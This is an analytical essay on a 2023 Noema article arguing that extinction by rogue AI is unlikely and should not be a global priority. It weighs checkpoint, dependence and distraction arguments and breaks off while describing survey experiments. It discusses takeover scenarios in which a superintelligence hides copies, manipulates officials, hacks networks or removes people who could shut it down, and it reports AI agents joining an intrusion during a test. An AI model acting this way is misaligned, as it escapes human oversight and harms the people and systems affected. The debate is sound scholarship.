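# Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie's case against making AI extinction a global priority

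## Who wrote the essay, what it answered and what it claims

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is an essay by four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, published in the magazine Noema on 18 July 2023. They also published a shorter version in The Economist. The researchers argue that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to drive humanity extinct. Such an AI would be better than humans at almost any cognitive task and would pursue its own goals against human interests and outside human control. The researchers also argue that people would have warning if the danger grew, and that making this risk one of the world's top priorities would draw attention and money away from harms that AI already causes.

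Some philosophers use "existential risk" to cover the permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia as well as extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recommend using the term only for extinction in the debate about AI, because that is what most participants have in mind. The Noema essay is also about extinction.

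### The two open letters

Three of the four authors belonged to Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal, whose members also hold posts at McGill University and the Université de Montréal. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He was Mila's scientific director in 2023, and that spring he signed two public appeals about the dangers of AI.

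The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not quickly agree to a pause. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Bengio was listed first among the prominent signatories, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, also signed. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio attributed his decision to sign to an "unexpected acceleration" in the field. At a press conference covered in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, he conceded that six months would be too short to find all the solutions.

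The body of the pause letter never mentions extinction. It raises the "loss of control of our civilization", but also propaganda and the automation of jobs. Several of its requests (watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm that AI causes) would make sense to someone worried only about present harms.

The essay quotes and answers the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which followed on 30 May. In a single sentence, the Center, a San Francisco non-profit, asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is listed first among the signatories, and Bengio second. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner of that award, did not, as DW's *Top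 AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted.

It is debatable how much the statement asked for, and the essay relies on a demanding reading. Richards and colleagues take a global priority to be one of society's highest. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, came close to that reading in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that future AI needed "the same level of effort". The Center also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. Richards and colleagues dispute that society can fully pursue both aims at once.

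### The authors

According to the biographies that Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie gave in 2023, Richards was an associate professor of computer science and neuroscience at McGill and held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila. Much of his research connects machine-learning algorithms with how the cortex and hippocampus work. Lajoie taught mathematics and statistics at the Université de Montréal, Sridhar taught computer science there, and both were core members of Mila.

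Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, where he led an organisation within Google Research that worked on basic research, products and infrastructure for AI. He was previously a distinguished engineer at Microsoft, according to the Carnegie Council's *AI, Movable Type, & Federated Learning, avec Blaise Aguera y Arcas* (2022). It also credits him with work on computer vision, language models and federated learning (training one model across many people's devices without collecting their data in one place).

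Three senior Google executives signed the extinction statement: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, James Manyika and Marian Rogers Croak. So although a Google executive who argues against putting AI research under nuclear-style government control has an obvious stake in the question, that stake is a poor guide to who took which side. Croak was a vice president at Google's centre for responsible AI, so her signature also slightly weakens the essay's complaint that leaders in AI ethics were conspicuously absent from both letters. The three Mila authors sympathise with many positions of AI ethicists but do not count themselves among them, and they think ethicists have often been unwilling to admit when models gained new abilities.

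### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the essay runs roughly as follows.

1. When one species has driven another extinct, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat.
2. AI cannot now do any of these on its own. It depends on people for energy, chips and upkeep, it cannot hunt anyone, and people decide how much infrastructure to build for it.
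3. To acquire such powers, a superintelligence would need something like a fully automated economy or autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction.
4. People would have to build these things or hand them over in visible steps. Each step is a checkpoint, a point at which they could notice the danger and intervene.
5. Extinction by rogue AI is therefore very unlikely, and there would be warning if it became likelier (from 1 to 4).
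6. Governments, funders and researchers have limited money, time and attention.
7. A global priority takes a large share of these, and rules that lawmakers design for a future superintelligence may do little about present harms or even obstruct the remedies.
8. Making extinction a global priority therefore has a cost, which falls on work against present harms (from 6 and 7).
9. However terrible an outcome is, its severity alone does not justify such a cost. Its probability counts too.
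10. Extinction by rogue AI therefore does not warrant the standing of climate change, nuclear war or pandemics (from 5, 8 and 9).

Steps 1 to 5 are about the risk, and steps 6 to 8 are about what attending to it would take away from other priorities. The conclusion depends on both. Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie accept pandemic preparation as a global priority even though it also uses up money and attention, so their objection to prioritizing AI extinction has to be that it would take too much from other priorities for the size of the risk. If precautions took nothing from other priorities, even a very small chance of extinction would be reason enough to take them.

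A simple inequality shows where each part does its work. Let *p* be the probability of extinction by rogue AI, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the risk that only early, top-priority action would remove, and *C* the harm that goes unaddressed meanwhile. Making extinction a priority is worth it when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The first part of the essay argues for a small *p*. The warning it expects also makes *r* small, because people could put off most of the effort until a checkpoint was near, provided the measures would still work when started late. The second part argues for a large *C*. Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie add that work on present harms may itself prevent the improbable catastrophe, which would make *r* smaller still.

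Step 9 is their answer to a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If *L* is infinite, any *p* above zero makes the product infinite, and they rightly refuse to base government policy on that. But the product can be worrying even if *L* is finite. With eight billion people alive, a *p* × *r* of one in a million still comes to 8,000 expected deaths, before counting any future generations. They put no number on "extremely unlikely", so it is unclear whether their *p* is small enough to support their conclusion.

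Swoboda and colleagues, including Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, treat the checkpoints and the claim about distraction as two separate arguments and find both unconvincing. They say they are not trying to represent any particular critic faithfully. The conclusion of their version of the checkpoint argument is that humans can prevent extinction by making the right decisions along the way. The essay first uses checkpoints more modestly, as red flags that the risk has become pressing enough to be a higher priority. This difference only partly answers the objection to Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie's argument, since a red flag is of little use to people who can no longer act on it.

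### What the authors concede

Richards and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They write that extinction by a superintelligent rogue AI is "not an impossibility" and call it scientifically possible in a way that hell is not. They also accept that AI could kill potentially millions of people through accident or misuse. Their example is a flawed system inside autonomous nuclear strike technology, which they think is a more likely source of disaster than a brilliant one. They compare it with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which runs on a fixed list of conditions stored on tape.

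Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie do not want research on extinction to stop. They say that work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended would be useful soon in any case. They grant that talk of rogue AI has drawn politicians' attention to AI safety, though they fear the tactic may backfire. They think most of the people raising the alarm are sincere.

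The three Mila researchers clarified some of this in September 2023, when they met Olivier Coutu. Coutu wanted the AI safety community to understand its critics better, and was puzzled that they saw extinction as a distraction but not other subjects in the news. He wrote up the conversation that October in *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023). Richards told him that he was glad to see people, conferences and even funding bodies devoted to the risk. But he objected to treating it like global warming, where every government contributes massive funds and every researcher has to think about the problem. He would have supported the May statement if it had read "Extinction from AI is something that researchers need to consider".

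The three also told Coutu that they preferred the phrase "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk from AI" because they were tired of opponents changing the scenario halfway through an argument. Sridhar described people who began with an AI that had its own goals and then, when questioned, replaced it with a human organisation using a powerful AI. Lajoie said that when he explained why he did not worry much about extinction, the other person would bring up risks that were very bad but not existential, as if he had denied those too.

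The complaint is reasonable, and the narrower phrase makes it clear what Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie doubt. It also shows that their argument covers less than the extinction statement, which refers to extinction "from AI" and leaves the mechanism open. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two main routes in the literature: an AI that pursues goals against human interests, and people who misuse AI or cause accidents with it, for instance by making a novel pathogen. Someone who signed the statement with engineered pathogens in mind has not changed the subject by saying so. Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie take misuse seriously as a cause of mass death, but their case for "very unlikely" covers only the rogue machine.

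### Richards on "general" intelligence

Richards had doubted the extinction scenario before the open letters, partly for a reason that isn't in the essay. In a 2022 interview on Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*, he objected to the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for an AI that can do the range of things a human can. He said that if "general" means good at literally everything, such an AI is mathematically impossible.

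He was referring to the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. For example, suppose a program sees ten digits, each a zero or a one, and has to guess the eleventh. For every string on which it guesses right, there is another with the same first ten digits but the opposite eleventh, on which it guesses wrong. So over all possible strings, every program is right exactly half the time. A method can beat chance only when the problems have some regularity that suits it.

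Richards saw the limits of this. "All possible problems" includes a great many that nobody would want solved, and he had only an intuition, not a proof, that no single system would cover all the useful ones. He expected separate AIs for science, robotics and conversation. He drew support from Gato, a system that DeepMind had trained on many kinds of task, because training within one domain still seemed to help more than training across all of them. He therefore thought that an AI that was good at writing code might build a better coder, but that this would not make the new coder better at anything else, such as manipulating people or escaping their control. He said he might change his mind if systems grew in scale, with no change in design or in how people fed them data, until nobody could find odd behaviour in them however hard they looked.

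Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, answered Richards in *Response to Blake Richards*. Byrnes takes "general" to mean the opposite of "specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", and thinks that Richards slipped into using it to mean "universal". On this reading, a generally intelligent machine need not know how to fold proteins. If asked to do it, the machine would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure. If no such program existed, it would read the literature and try to invent one. Byrnes imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann a computing cluster, access to the relevant research and thirty years. Von Neumann might well build a protein-folding system, and with other resources he might build a robot traffic guard or a chemical factory. Folding proteins, directing traffic and making chemicals require almost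 no expertise in common, but working out what system could do each job and then building it takes much the same skill.

Part of this disagreement is over what counts as an AGI. Richards had suggested that a society of specialists is collectively good at everything, and wondered whether a group of specialised AIs would count as an AGI. Byrnes replied that it certainly would. Byrnes also defended Richards when a commenter suspected him of misusing the theorem, pointing out that Richards had already set the bizarre tasks aside. The remaining question is whether skill at solving new problems carries over from one field to the next, which is an empirical matter that the theorem cannot settle. The theorem applies to humans too, and Richards agreed that a machine could be as general as a human, perhaps even somewhat more general.

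Richards still held this view after the essay came out. The summary of a podcast episode from that November, *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards* (Krohn, 2023), says he explains why the AGI concept "isn't real". The essay, however, doesn't rely on that view. Its authors call superintelligence hard to define and far from a consensus idea, but suppose for the sake of argument that it arrives anyway. The essay's case is therefore unaffected even if Byrnes is right on every point. But because they grant superintelligence, the authors can't count on the machine being bad at planning or persuasion. They have to show that physical limits and human vigilance would hold back a system that is better than people at both.

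## Why the authors think extinction by rogue AI is unlikely

Richards and colleagues start with an argument they often hear, that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones extinct, so a superintelligence would do the same to us. Dan Hendrycks has come close to saying this. He, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that humans, as the dominant species, helped drive woolly mammoths and Neanderthals to extinction, and that AIs could become like an invasive species. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks also proposed a mechanism in which some varieties of AI spread more than others, so selfish traits can accumulate even if no AI intends harm.

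### The argument from past extinctions

The authors reply that intelligence does not decide which species survive. They cite the Late Devonian, about 372 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

Geologists mostly support the example, though they disagree about how much plants contributed. In *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, Algeo and Shen (2023) favour plants as the trigger. On their account, spreading roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. The nutrients fed huge algal blooms, and the water lost its oxygen. Burying so much organic carbon also cooled the climate. Algeo has argued for this explanation since the 1990s, but he and Shen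 admit that nobody has found an important new plant group that appeared just before the extinction.

In *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change*, Dodd, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one step in this explanation by measuring phosphate in carbonate rocks from Australia, China and Nevada. They found short pulses of phosphorus in the Devonian sea around the time of the extinction. Plants could have caused these pulses, but so could volcanic eruptions, and modelling by Filippelli, Smart and colleagues (2023) suggests that both contributed. The essay calls plants "a cause", which is about as much as the evidence supports. The death toll is less certain. Dodd and colleagues put it at about 80% of marine fauna, while other estimates are nearer 40% of marine species.

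The example of Devonian plants shows that a species can exterminate others without being intelligent. Someone worried about AI can accept this, because their worry only requires that a very large advantage in intelligence be dangerous. The example is not evidence for or against that claim.

The authors then argue that AI cannot yet destroy humanity in any of the three ways that species have destroyed others. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply the resources it uses. It has no body to hunt with, and although it could kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, people would first have to build those weapons and let it control them. People also control its effect on the climate or habitat, because they build the data centers.

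The human record is harder to fit into this scheme. Algeo and Shen describe an extinction that humans began at least 50,000 years ago. For most of that time, people killed off large animals mainly by hunting them or out-competing other predators. In about the last 250 years, the main cause has been habitat loss, and climate change is likely to follow. So one species has used all three routes. Algeo and Shen distinguish the immediate cause of an extinction from the ultimate cause behind it, and they say the ultimate cause here has always been human technology. The essay's three routes are all immediate causes. An unarmed human could do little to a mammoth, so AI's inability to physically hunt us today is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could arrange.

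Richards and colleagues also know of no species other than humans that has wiped out a less intelligent one, and no species has ever faced a superintelligence of its own making. With so few relevant cases, past extinctions cannot support a confident forecast in either direction.

A better evolutionary reason for optimism is that people do the selecting. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, including in software. But he and Simon Friederich have argued that AI development is more like domestication, because developers choose the traits they want, which can include docility. This argument is more specific than the essay's remark that natural selection very often produces cooperation between species, but it is limited because breeders can only select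 for traits they can detect.

The best-known argument for rogue AI doesn't rely on evolution. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, specifying exactly what we want an AI to do is very hard, and an AI with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Boudry thinks the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. Richards and colleagues do not discuss it. They answer a weak argument about species well, but their answer does not show that extinction is unlikely.

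### The argument from dependence

Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie think extinction by rogue AI is unlikely mainly because AI depends on people to mine metals, ship parts, build power plants and chip factories, and lay cables. They say a superintelligence would presumably recognize this and try to preserve us, since we are as fundamental to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. They therefore think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, is much more likely than competition.

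The idea dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on "the lower animals" (quoted in Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*). The comparison is less comforting than Butler intended, given how people treat the animals they depend on. But farming has not made chickens extinct, and the essay only needs to rule out extinction.

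Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to study when depending on people would lead AIs to help them. Helping uses resources that an AI could otherwise use to copy itself. If everyone benefits from the help, including rival AIs, the rivals outcompete the helpful AIs. Helpful AIs can still outcompete their rivals if people reward them specifically. For example, a fault might disable many copies of a model at once, and people might choose to restore the models that had served them well. This works only if people can identify those models and the AIs cannot easily restore themselves.

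One of their results supports Richards and colleagues' argument. If AIs cannot recover from failures without people, a shrinking human population also weakens the AIs, and under the model's assumptions they never drive humanity extinct. This protection can disappear once AIs can grow on their own.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a simple condition for when a deal is possible. Suppose there is one unit of resources, and an AI that does not care about people at all. Let *θ* be how productive the AI is without human help, as a fraction of how productive it is with it. If the AI works alone, it keeps everything and produces *θ*. If it gives people a share *x* in return for their help, it produces 1 − *x*. It gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*. Now let *h* be the share that people need in order to be as well off as they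 were before AI, and assume this is also enough to keep them working. A deal can benefit both sides only if

*θ* < 1 − *h*.

For example, if AI makes resources so productive that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before, then *h* is 0.25. Deals of this kind end once the AI can do three-quarters as well alone as it can with people's help. The AI's overall capability multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. So the authors are right to care about physical dependence and not just intelligence, since even a brilliant AI can have reason to trade. But these deals end before the AI is fully independent. Their end need not mean extinction, because Mohseni is asking whether people are better off than before AI. An AI that still needed workers would have reason to keep them alive, even if it kept them poor.

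Yoshua Bengio replied to this kind of argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), without naming his Mila colleagues. He wrote that mutually beneficial deals hold only when neither side can be sure enough of defeating the other, and that nobody can count on such a balance with a superintelligence. He agreed that robotics lagged behind other AI, but argued that an AI with the skills of a robotics researcher could speed it up. In his view, an AI that could do its physical work with robots would have a reason to get rid of humanity, because people could otherwise switch it off.

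Bengio and his co-authors developed the point in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They note that a predator needs its prey, so hunting it to extinction would harm the predator. They think an invasive species is a closer comparison, since companies design AI to do what people do and so to occupy our niche. They also doubt that a rogue AI would be harmless while it still depended on people. It could pay people to do its work, covertly influence leaders or hack infrastructure, and keep to a deal only until it no longer had to.

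Some economists' arguments support the opposite conclusion. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), even a moderately patient superintelligence would have little incentive to prey on people, because they could respond by producing less in the future. A self-sufficient one would have little reason to steal at all, although it might still do great damage as a side effect. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the damage, the more they would offer. But if it could make everything itself, it is unclear what they could offer that it would want.

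Richards and colleagues accept that AI's dependence on humans could end. They say that if mining, shipping, logistics, power, chip-making and construction were all fully automated, a superintelligence might decide that humans are "superfluous or a drain on resources" and kill us. They and Bengio therefore largely agree about what could happen if automation went that far, but disagree about how soon it could and whether people would stop it.

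The authors' threshold may also be too high. An AI could do without us before it had automated the whole economy, once it had enough machines to keep itself running and to build the rest. Nobody knows how many machines that would take.

### The checkpoints as an argument

The authors describe four checkpoints. First, the path to a fully automated economy would be long, and people could intervene at each major step. Second, governments would have to build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, in which case "we should indeed be ringing alarm bells". Third, people would have to approve and build each expansion of AI's infrastructure. Fourth, an AI might manipulate people into doing these things for it, so the authors recommend teaching people about AI and building tools against manipulation, as companies already do against phishing.

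Manipulation is the weakest of the four because it could defeat the others. People would notice a new chip factory, but they couldn't easily tell that the planning official who approved it had been deceived. An AI might not have to deceive anyone, because companies already automate mines and warehouses to save money, and they would continue whether or not this helped a rogue AI.

Swoboda and colleagues combine the essay's checkpoints with similar remarks by other sceptics:

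1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing through several checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and keep the ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

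They object that anyone who relies on a checkpoint after superintelligence arrives is underestimating it. Such a machine could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion, break into military networks, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down.

This objection is convincing about weapons and shutdown, where secrecy and hacking could be enough. It is less convincing about the supply chain, because an AI with money and stolen passwords would still depend on people to make its chips. The physical economy is therefore the authors' strongest checkpoint.

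Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the checkpoint before superintelligence, when people can still decline to build it. But people would have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate in not building it. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and developers understand little of how their systems work. Competition also gives each company a reason to play down the danger. As evidence, they point out that no leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Co-author Risto Uuk works at that institute, so he is hardly neutral about its letter, but the labs' failure to join is documented.

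### Where the checkpoints stand in late 2026

Physical automation has moved slowly compared with AI. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, the fourth year in a row above half a million. That is a large but steady flow. Humanoid robots, which could take over jobs designed for human bodies, were a tiny fraction of the total. These figures predate the last two years of AI progress, so we cannot tell from them whether Bengio's feedback from AI to robotics has begun.

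Governments reached at least one agreement on AI and weapons before the danger arrived. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The authors had already said that everyone could probably accept this rule. But the statement included no way to check compliance, and it does not cover biological weapons or other kinds of autonomous weapons.

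AI's energy use is growing, but from a small base. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected a little under 3% for 2030. It expected their emissions to stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total until 2035. The authors were therefore right that AI is not a leading cause of climate change. But this is weaker evidence against extinction than it may seem, because a rogue AI could compete with us for land or energy even if its emissions were low.

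AI is advancing fastest at a checkpoint the essay leaves out, which is AI's part in building its successors. Having granted superintelligence, its authors look for obstacles in the physical world. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures the length of these tasks, which are mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, and reports the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. They also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. This progress doesn't itself overcome physical obstacles such as building power plants, but it shortens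 the time people have to notice the later checkpoints. If AI can do robotics research too, it could also bring those checkpoints closer.

The three Mila authors discussed their expectations in September 2023. Richards expected something like Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", a collection of separate systems that each do a bounded job, to develop before AI agents that pursue goals over many steps, though he gave no dates. His doubts about general intelligence led him to expect specialised systems. That order has not held. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that in September 2026 it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Richards was more accurate about robotics, which he expected to advance much more slowly than software.

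Lajoie expected models to improve generally but keep failing at very specific tasks, so they would not match human robustness for some time. This prediction is harder to test because "for some time" has no end date. METR's measure is compatible with it, because a model that reaches 27 hours on that measure still fails half the time on tasks of that length. But such failures offer little protection when anyone can run thousands of copies and keep the attempts that work.

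### Whether people act at checkpoints

People have shown that they can reject data centres. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

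This gives some support to the authors' hope that dealing with ordinary problems will also make the improbable catastrophe less likely. Voters restricted AI's infrastructure without needing to believe anything about superintelligence. But these were local decisions, and a company can often build somewhere else. A town that objects to its water bill may change its mind if the company offers to pay it. A checkpoint works as the authors intend only if people recognise the danger and respond to it.

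There have been many warning signs. Lo and Zhao recount that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion into another company's systems during a test. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though he said no incident had prompted the delay.

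Anthropic's delay is closer to what the authors had in mind, because a developer stopped for safety reasons before building something more powerful. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors don't have to wait.

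## Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

Richards and colleagues say that making extinction a global priority would hurt people whom AI already harms or soon will. The present harms they list include mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions, job losses, military misuse and the concentration of wealth and power. They are perhaps most worried about people using AI to manipulate other people.

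Some of these harms are easy to document in AI systems that are not superintelligent. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 facial-recognition cameras, although a city ordinance restricted such searches. That month a federal judge in California let job applicants aged 40 and over sue Workday, a maker of hiring software, as a group. They allege that its screening tools discriminated against them by age, which Workday denies. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women and children.

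### How the crowding out would work

Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie start from the fact that people and institutions have finite attention. People take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a whole society can focus on the same thing. Because extinction is so severe, they expect the prospect of it to distort public understanding, and they fear it will also draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration.

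Richards was especially worried about politicians. He said in September 2023 that a politician who hears a long list of AI risks will remember only a few, and that extinction will certainly be one of them. The politician might then forget a warning that current models are biased and unfit for mortgage calculations.

Attention to extinction could also harm research. Sridhar feared that the open letters would draw people and money towards a group whose approach she found too mathematical, and away from the broader community that includes AI ethicists. In a smaller example from the essay, researchers who had to answer questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk might spend less time checking whether that work was reproducible or amplified social biases.

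Rules designed for a future superintelligence might also fit present problems badly. A limit on publishing models and training data makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control. But outsiders use published models to find out how AI works, and small companies use them to compete with large ones, so the same limit could hinder transparency and protect monopolies.

Finally, the three Mila researchers think warnings about future models make current ones look nearly human. Companies may then trust current models with work they cannot do, and the researchers hold those who gave the warnings partly responsible for the resulting harm.

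These claims need separate evidence, because a politician could forget about mortgages even if the public did not, and a bad rule could do damage without distracting anyone.

### Pascal's wager with numbers

The deaths of all eight billion people alive today would be a finite loss, unlike the infinite loss in Pascal's wager. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 8 million lives, but at 1 in a billion it is 8 lives, and almost any serious present harm deserves more attention.

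The comparison with Pascal is stronger against people who also count future generations. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives, a probability of 1 in a billion gives an expected loss of about 10,000 lives, and assuming more future lives can make that number arbitrarily large. But at a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is worrying even counting only people alive today.

However large the risk of extinction, work on it also has to reduce that risk to save any lives. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation. The dispute is therefore about how likely extinction is and whether early work would make it less likely, and calling the argument a Pascal's wager doesn't answer either question.

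Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction-level harm. A 5% chance of extinction itself would mean an expected loss of 400 million lives. Bengio says such probabilities are not "Pascal's wager territory", and adds that many unacceptable losses on the way to superintelligence are finite anyway.

Richards distrusts such surveys. He compares them to asking paleontologists for probabilities about the colour of an extinct dinosaur, which would look scientific even though nobody knows the answer. This is a fair criticism of the 5% figure, but if nobody knows, then Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie don't know that extinction is "extremely unlikely" either.

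They also argue that most AI researchers reject the wager in practice, since they keep working in the field and would not want governments to bomb data centers or outlaw the chips used for AI. This is weak evidence, because a researcher can believe that the risk is 1% and still oppose bombing, which might start a war and fail to stop AI. Researchers can also stay in the field because they benefit from a good career while everyone else shares the danger.

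### The asteroid comparison

Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie point out that an asteroid could also destroy humanity, yet society spends relatively little on preventing this because the probability is low. The National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019) estimates that an asteroid 10 kilometres across, big enough to kill everyone, hits the Earth about once every 120 million years on average. That is a chance of about 1 in 1.2 million per century, or an expected loss of about 67 lives a year. Smaller asteroids hit more often. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million objects over 150 years and found three impacts. From this they estimate a chance of about 9 in 100,000 per year that an asteroid of at least 140 metres, large enough to devastate a region,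 will strike the Earth.

Governments spend money on defence against asteroids. In its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids. Congress then gave the telescope alone $300 million, according to the Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

That is tiny compared with spending on clean energy, so the authors are right that asteroids are not a top global priority. But their example also shows a government acting early on a very improbable risk. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the asteroids a kilometre or more across, which it did by the end of 2010. NASA has now catalogued nearly all of them and found none on a collision course, according to the National Academies, and this search is part of the reason people can relax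 about the largest asteroids.

The comparison with asteroids assumes that the two risks are about equally small, but nobody can estimate the risk from AI by counting objects in the sky, as astronomers do for asteroids. If AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction this century, it would be 1,200 times as likely to do so as asteroids. Someone who thinks the chance is that high can accept everything Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie say about asteroids and still want AI near the top of the list of global priorities.

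### How improbable a risk must be before people can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk that can be ignored. Price's argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set the risk aside, much as criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person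 is so bad.

Price accepts that the principle could forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster, but replies that people then have to rely on expert judgement. Price adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

The aviation figure is hard to apply, because it is a rate per flight and nobody has said what counts as one flight for AI. Price was also mainly criticizing a *Nature* editorial from June 2023 that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Richards and colleagues want research on extinction to continue, so they already take the risk seriously in Price's minimal sense. A low bar for paying attention doesn't settle how much a government should spend. But with that bar, Richards and colleagues can't as easily rest their case on "extremely unlikely", because they would have to show that they are very unlikely to be wrong.

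### What extinction headlines do to public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best direct test of the distraction claim, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

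Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real news that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In the first study, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study participants instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they rated all three.

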